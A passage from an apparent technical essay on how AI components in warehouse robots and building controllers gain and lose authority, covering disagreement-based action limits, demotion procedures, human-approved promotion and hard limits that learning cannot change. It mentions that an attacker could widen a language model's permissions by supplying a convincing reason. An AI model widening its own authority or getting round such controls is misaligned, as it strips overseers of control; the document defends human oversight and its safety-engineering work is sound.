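where μ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, σ is the spread of their predictions and u is the upper limit. With a limit of 45°F and an average prediction of 44.2°F, a spread of 0.5°F passes and a spread of 1°F does not. The AI therefore has fewer permitted actions when the networks disagree, and if none remain, the old controller takes over. This is an elegant way to reduce authority gradually. But networks that learned from the same data can agree with each other and all be wrong, so the robot also needs simple external checks such as the approved map.

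Frequent model updates make it hard to gather enough evidence about components that keep learning. The hotel controller's second version is designed to train every night and can replace its own weights before morning. On a strict reading of the 3/n rule, the evidence starts again with each replacement, so a version replaced nightly never accumulates more than a day of it. Ali and colleagues instead rely on limits that learning cannot change, such as a maximum valve movement of 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle. They also score each new version before it takes over and keep the old one so they can switch back quickly. Eide and Holt are more cautious. They cap the autonomy of robots that learn on site and set a lower cap for most robots that learn from a whole fleet.

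The threshold for gate interventions has to allow for chance. If a robot averages two interventions per 100 hours, it will have five or more in about one 100-hour period in 19 even when nothing has changed, and seven or more in about one in 220. A threshold of five would therefore cause many needless demotions. A drop in interventions also deserves attention, because it could mean that the planner has improved or that the gate has stopped detecting hazards.

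Demotion needs a procedure, since a planner may lose its authority while the arm is holding a crate. Eide and Holt propose a fixed sequence in which the robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits. If no supervisor is on shift, the planner has nobody to advise, and the robot should stay stopped.

Unlike with other components, taking authority away from a safety gate removes protection. If the warehouse gate's laser scanner fails, the gate should keep its authority to stop the robot, and the planner should lose its authority to drive it.

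### Why a component shouldn't promote itself

A component can lose authority automatically because a needless demotion usually wastes only time, at least on a machine with a safe fallback, whereas a needless promotion can injure someone. Demotion is also more urgent, since a robot with a failing sensor can't wait for people to meet and decide, while a promotion can be delayed by a few days.

A component is a poor judge of its own readiness for more authority. A fault that makes it dangerous may also make it confident, and training a planner to finish orders quickly may bias it toward a higher speed limit. If a language model could widen its own permissions by giving a good reason, an attacker could widen them by supplying that reason.

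In Luo and colleagues' trials, the AI could send recommendations, but the building's control system ignored them until a human operator flipped a switch. The AI automatically lost its authority if it violated a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce a valid action. The researchers and the company running the building controls could also shut it off, and then only the company could switch it back on.

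The hotel controller's rule is looser, because a unit can become active without an operator's decision once its predicted violation rate is low enough. It loses that status automatically when the measured rate reaches 60%, and the gap between the two thresholds helps prevent rapid switching. As a second barrier, the software writes to a unit's valve only if a separate register lists that unit as live. The tests also found that 78 of the 104 units reported being active while the software was still withholding their commands. It would be dangerous if units reported being inactive while the software was still sending their commands, so after every change of status, engineers should test what a component can actually do.

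Some increases in authority can safely happen without a person approving each one. If the warehouse robot slows to 0.5 m/s in a dusty aisle, it may speed up again in a clean one, provided that people approved the higher speed in advance and a fixed rule restores it. The rule must use a measurement from outside the component whose authority depends on it, such as a reading from a separate dust sensor rather than the camera model's own visibility score.
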